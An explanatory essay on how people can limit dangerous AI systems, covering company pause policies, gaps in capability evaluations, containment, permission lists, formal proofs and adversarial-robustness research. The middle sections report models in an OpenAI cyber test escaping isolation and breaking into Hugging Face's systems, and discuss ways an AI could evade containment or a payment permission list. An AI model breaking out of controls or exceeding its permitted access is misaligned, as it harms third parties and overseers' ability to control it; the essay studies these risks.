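Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, objects that limits that rise with a company's confidence amount to no limits. He has a point, since such limits restrain the company only if somebody else judges whether its confidence is justified. He also notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a measure of progress. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity.

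Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can count as Critical by devising and carrying out novel cyberattacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

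On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this threshold. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Acting before it was sure is sensible if people might not recognise the most dangerous strategies. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning (training with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

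Companies have been less willing to bind themselves in advance. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable. It replaced that policy in February (Anthropic, 2026), and an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reports. OpenAI can similarly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, under a clause quoted by Fortune (2025). Some outsiders now consider such pledges worthless, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi.

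Anthropic has slowed development without a binding pledge. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

These pauses show that companies can stop for a while, but a limit on dangerous systems has to hold everywhere. If five companies could exceed the limit and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all five do is only 59%. A limit also delays the benefits a more capable system would bring, such as new treatments for diseases.

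### Why evaluations miss some dangers

A limit on capability works only if people can tell when a system has reached it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can prove that a system has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, would not have changed, because the model itself was the same.

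Evaluators also test only for dangers they have thought of. They usually start with a possible disaster, work out which abilities an AI system would need to cause it, and write tasks that require those abilities. They write no tests for routes to disaster that nobody has thought of, just as the defender's payoff table had no column for attack C. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that people have missed. Evaluators could not use training to bring out such an ability, because they would have no examples to train the model on.

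Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has one dangerous ability, and that the tests cover 60% of the abilities it might be. If the tests never miss an ability they cover, a system that passes them all still has a chance of being dangerous of

0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%.

Repeating the same tests would not reduce this figure. Testing for more abilities could, but evaluators don't know how much their tests cover, because working that out would require a list of the dangers they have not thought of.

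Companies also test for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the weaker one, or too soon afterwards for the next round of tests to catch it. A careful company would therefore stop some way below the level it believes to be dangerous, but it cannot tell from its tests how large that margin should be.

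### Fewer options

People can also try to limit what a capable system can do. Suppose a system only answers yes or no when people ask whether a mathematical statement has a proof. One question allows two possible outputs, 20 questions allow about a million possible sets of answers, and a page of free text allows more possible outputs than anyone could list.

People can restrict the system further by requiring it to prove its statements. A simple program checks each proof and reports only whether it is valid, so nobody has to understand the system's reasoning. The system could still withhold a proof, but it could not get a false statement accepted if the checker works correctly.

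Yudkowsky objects that nearly all real problems offer more options than they seem to, as in his example of the game-playing machine that pays a bystander to punch its opponent. He proposes assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence cannot be contained if its options are more complicated than those of a mathematical system of this kind. He bases that figure on judgement rather than data.

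Yudkowsky accepts that some physical effects are useless to an attacker. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, for example, but nobody could use it to steer the Moon. It is hard to know which effects a superior system could use. He leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in containing an AI system is closer to 20% or 80%, even when the system is on an isolated computer with no rich way to communicate.

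OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident shows that a task that looks narrow to the people who set it can still give a model a route to other companies' computers. It doesn't show how often models would do the same in ordinary use, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test.

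OpenAI has since added more barriers, so that a model that breaks through one should still have no access to the internet. This helps only if the barriers don't share a flaw. Stricter isolation also makes a system less useful, since one that only proves theorems cannot run a laboratory or answer customers.

### Lists of permitted actions

A block list names the actions that a system may not take and allows all others, while a permission list allows only the actions it names. An action that nobody has thought of is on neither list, so the block list allows it and the permission list forbids it.

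Suppose an AI system pays a firm's bills. A block list stops payments to accounts that people have reported for fraud, so a payment to a new fraudulent account goes through. A permission list might instead allow one payment a month of up to £5,000 to each of 40 approved suppliers. This stops the payment to the new account and limits the possible loss to £200,000 a month (40 × £5,000), without anyone having to predict how the system would try to steal.

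This limit holds only if the system cannot change the list and the payment software enforces it correctly. If the system can edit a supplier's bank details, it can send the money elsewhere without making a forbidden payment. The £200,000 counts only the money paid out. If the system can also write emails, it might persuade an employee to do something that the list does not cover.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents can attack through a system's legitimate functions, and can do harm through a series of individually harmless steps. With 50 permitted actions, there are nearly 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Limits on totals, such as the amount paid in a month, help against some harmful sequences.

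OpenAI took a similar approach after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work and let it resume only under new controls. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter security, and much of the work on Astra was still paused in mid-August. Such restrictions stop useful work along with any attacks, which gives staff who want their work back a reason to push for a longer list of permitted work.

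### Mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can cover every strategy at once. Suppose an AI system controls the water flowing into a 100-litre tank. The inlet lets in at most 5 litres a minute. A separate device checks the level every minute and, if it is above 95 litres, keeps the inlet shut for the next minute.

If the level is 95 litres or less, it can be at most 100 a minute later. If it is between 95 and 100, the inlet is shut, so the level cannot rise. A tank that starts at or below 100 litres therefore never overflows, whatever commands the system gives, and the proof requires no assumptions about the system's intelligence or plans.

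But the proof is about a description of the tank, and the real tank may differ. If the sensor reads 3 litres too low, the inlet can still be open at 98 litres, and the level can reach 103. Engineers could correct for this by shutting the inlet at 92, but only if they knew about the error. The description also leaves out rain, a second pipe, and a technician whom the system persuades to disconnect the device.

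A proof that software is correct may not protect it against attacks that exploit hardware behaviour the proof leaves out. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. They spent about 20 person-years on the proof and its tools, for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof still relied on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that extract secrets by exploiting the ways ordinary processors save time. Programmers had generally left these effects out of their descriptions of processors, so a proof based on such a description gave no protection against these attacks.

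It is also much easier to define "the tank does not overflow" than "the system does not harm people". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI hopes these will develop into safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But it concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Even a good safety case is an argument from evidence, so it gives less certainty than a proof.

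### Training on some attacks and meeting others

Machine learning researchers have studied a formal version of the defender's problem. An attacker can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Training the classifier on pictures altered in this way makes it better at resisting similar changes, but the attacker may use a different kind.

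Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, defined the problem as follows. For each picture x, let S(x) be the set of altered versions that the defender trains against, and T(x) the set that the attacker can use. The attack is unforeseen if T(x) contains everything in S(x) and more. For a classifier f, let L_S(f) be the average loss when the attacker chooses the version in S(x) with the highest loss for each picture, and L_T(f) the same for T(x). Since the attacker can still choose anything in S(x), L_T(f) is at least as large as L_S(f). The defender can estimate L_S(f) but wants to know how much larger L_T(f) could be.

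Dai and colleagues divided the classifier into a part h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a part that turns the features into an answer. They defined the variation V(h, T) as the largest distance between the features of any two versions of a picture in T, averaged over pictures. They then proved that

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσV(h, T),

where ρ and σ limit how quickly the loss and the answer can change as their inputs change. If no alteration moves the features very far, no alteration can do much harm, even one that the defender has never seen.

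The defender does not know T, so she cannot calculate V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assumed that some increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every h that the classifier could use. Under this assumption, the defender can lower the upper bound on her extra loss by reducing V(h, S), the variation across the attacks she knows.

They proved that such a function exists for some common kinds of attack if h is linear, but it need not exist otherwise. If S contains only unaltered pictures, V(h, S) is always zero, which generally gives no information about T. They could not establish that the function exists for neural networks in general, and they warned that the limit can be too loose to predict real losses. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can only alter pictures, so it does not apply if the attacker breaks into the computer and changes the answers.

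Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested a related method on small colour photographs. They trained two classifiers against one type of attack that limits the total size of the changes to a picture. They also penalised the second classifier when altering a picture changed its outputs by a large amount.

| Attack | Correct answers with ordinary robust training | Correct answers with the added penalty |
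|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 89% |
| The type used in training | 70% | 70% |
| Small changes to every pixel | 28% | 34% |
| Changes of colour | 45% | 65% |
| Small shifts in the positions of pixels | 2% | 48% |
| Worst of the four attacks for each picture | 1% | 31% |

Shifting pixels cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 70% to 2%, although it had seemed well defended until then. The penalty helped a great deal, even though the classifier had not seen that attack. But an attacker who could choose among all four attacks still succeeded on more than two-thirds of the pictures, and training took about twice as long.

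Other recent results are mixed. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 240 combinations of design choices on six image datasets. On two of the datasets, the best classifiers stayed above 80% accuracy under all five test conditions. However, only three of those conditions were new to the classifiers, since the other two were unaltered images and the type of attack used in training. The best design overall averaged about 66% accuracy.

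Defences seem to carry over best between closely related attacks. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on one attack identified others built on similar principles with 99.8% accuracy on average, but did less well against a more distinct type. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), researchers trained detectors of harmful software against one of two very different attacks. Training against the first did not reliably help against the second, and the reverse did not help at all. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026) still describes existing methods' gains against diverse attacks as limited.

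Another approach is to clean every picture before classifying it, without checking whether anyone has altered it. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that cleaning generally works better than training the classifier on altered pictures when the type of attack is new, but that training works better against new attacks of a familiar type. Some cleaning methods also rely on a model of what normal pictures look like, and their accuracy drops sharply on a different collection of pictures.

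All these experiments probably make unforeseen attacks look easier to handle than they are, because researchers can only test a defence against attacks that somebody has already thought of. Most of the classifiers are also small, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how larger systems would perform.

### Hardening the targets

People can also protect what an attacker would need to damage. They then need a list of important targets instead of a list of attacks. Generous and colleagues similarly prefer to prepare for classes of threat, partly because warning about a class is often easier than working out exactly how an enemy would create a particular threat.

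Fixing a software flaw blocks every attack that depends on it. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to use AI agents to attack their own systems first, but only in closed and audited test environments, because the agents are themselves dangerous.

Repairing most of a program's flaws can still leave it poorly protected. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders repair 80 of them, and an attacker independently finds ten of the original 100. The attacker then has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that still works. If the defenders repair 99, the chance falls to 10%. Defenders do better if they search with the same tools as the attacker, because they are more likely to find the same flaws. Many small organisations don't install repairs, which can also fail or create new flaws.

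Backups reduce the damage when protection fails. A copy of a hospital's records on a disconnected disk survives a software attack, whichever flaw the attacker used. But the copy has to be sound when the hospital makes it. If an attacker corrupts records for 60 days before anyone notices, and the hospital keeps each copy for only 30 days, every copy it has left is corrupted. The hospital therefore has to keep some old copies and practise restoring them, which takes storage and staff time.

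Clean indoor air works in a similar way against airborne disease. Filters remove particles that carry a virus whether or not anyone has identified it. In a standard model, the chance that a person in a room with one infectious person catches the disease is

1 − e^(−qbt/Q),

where q is the number of infectious doses released per hour, b is how much air a person breathes per hour, t is the time they share the room, and Q is how much clean air the room receives per hour. Suppose they share a room for four hours, breathing half a cubic metre of air per hour.

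| Clean air per hour | Risk with 25 doses released per hour | Risk with 250 doses released per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 250 cubic metres | 18% | 86% |
| 1,250 cubic metres | 4% | 33% |

More clean air helps against both diseases, but a sufficiently infectious one still spreads. The model assumes that the air mixes evenly, and filters would do nothing about a disease that spreads through food or water. Filters also need equipment, electricity and maintenance, even in years without an epidemic. But they reduce ordinary infections such as flu, so people get some benefit even if nobody attacks. Repaired software and backups have similar everyday benefits, since they also protect against criminals and accidents.

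### Learning from small incidents

Defenders can also learn from the first few attacks what they failed to foresee. They don't have to recognise the strategy beforehand, but they must survive it, notice the damage and find the cause. The Hugging Face incident met these conditions, and OpenAI changed its security within weeks. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models reached real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

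Incident reports help other organisations only if they arrive in time. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit this law and European rules. An attack that reaches ten new organisations a day would reach 150 in 15 days, but only ten if all organisations received a warning and acted on it within a day. Even a one-day alert would be too late if the attack reached all its targets in the first hour. Fast reporting also produces more false alarms, and companies may hesitate to reveal embarrassing failures.

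Dai and colleagues gave a formal version of this approach in 2025. The defender gets a grace period after discovering each new attack, during which her losses may be fairly high, but afterwards they must fall to a lower limit. They then retrained classifiers as new attacks appeared, and found that training against one attack could weaken the defence against another. When they retrained the ordinary classifier only on shifted pixels, its accuracy against the original attack fell from 70% to 45%. When they next retrained it only on small changes to every pixel, its accuracy against shifted pixels fell from 55% to 11%. The penalty and training on earlier attacks each reduced these drops.

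An organisation could make the same mistake by rebuilding its defences around the latest incident. It can avoid this by continuing to test itself against older ones. That takes more work each year, as the list of known attacks grows.

### The price of blanket caution

Prey at level 4 of naivety survive a predator but lose too much food by hiding from it. People could overreact to AI in the same way. In one 2022 experiment, Dai and colleagues reduced a classifier's variation and raised its accuracy against the worst of several attacks from 1.1% to 14.7%. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by almost as much, from 85.9% to 72.7%.

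If all mistakes are equally harmful, this defence is worthwhile only if at least 49% of pictures come from attackers. If a mistake on an attacked picture is 100 times as harmful as one on an ordinary picture, the defence is worthwhile once attacks make up about 1% of pictures. It would do more harm than good in most uses of an image classifier, but it might be worthwhile for a classifier that controls access to a dangerous laboratory.

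People can reserve the strictest defences for places where a single failure would be disastrous, such as power grids and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. This requires knowing how much damage is possible, which is usually easier than knowing how an attacker would cause it. But a superior system might do great harm through something that people considered unimportant.

Competition adds to the disadvantages of caution, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge. An agreement under which all companies pause together would reduce this disadvantage, though everyone would still lose the benefits of faster progress. Generous and colleagues add that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise. This reluctance makes it easier to start with defences that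 are useful anyway, such as backups and cleaner air, than with a limit on capability, whose main benefit is preventing a disaster.
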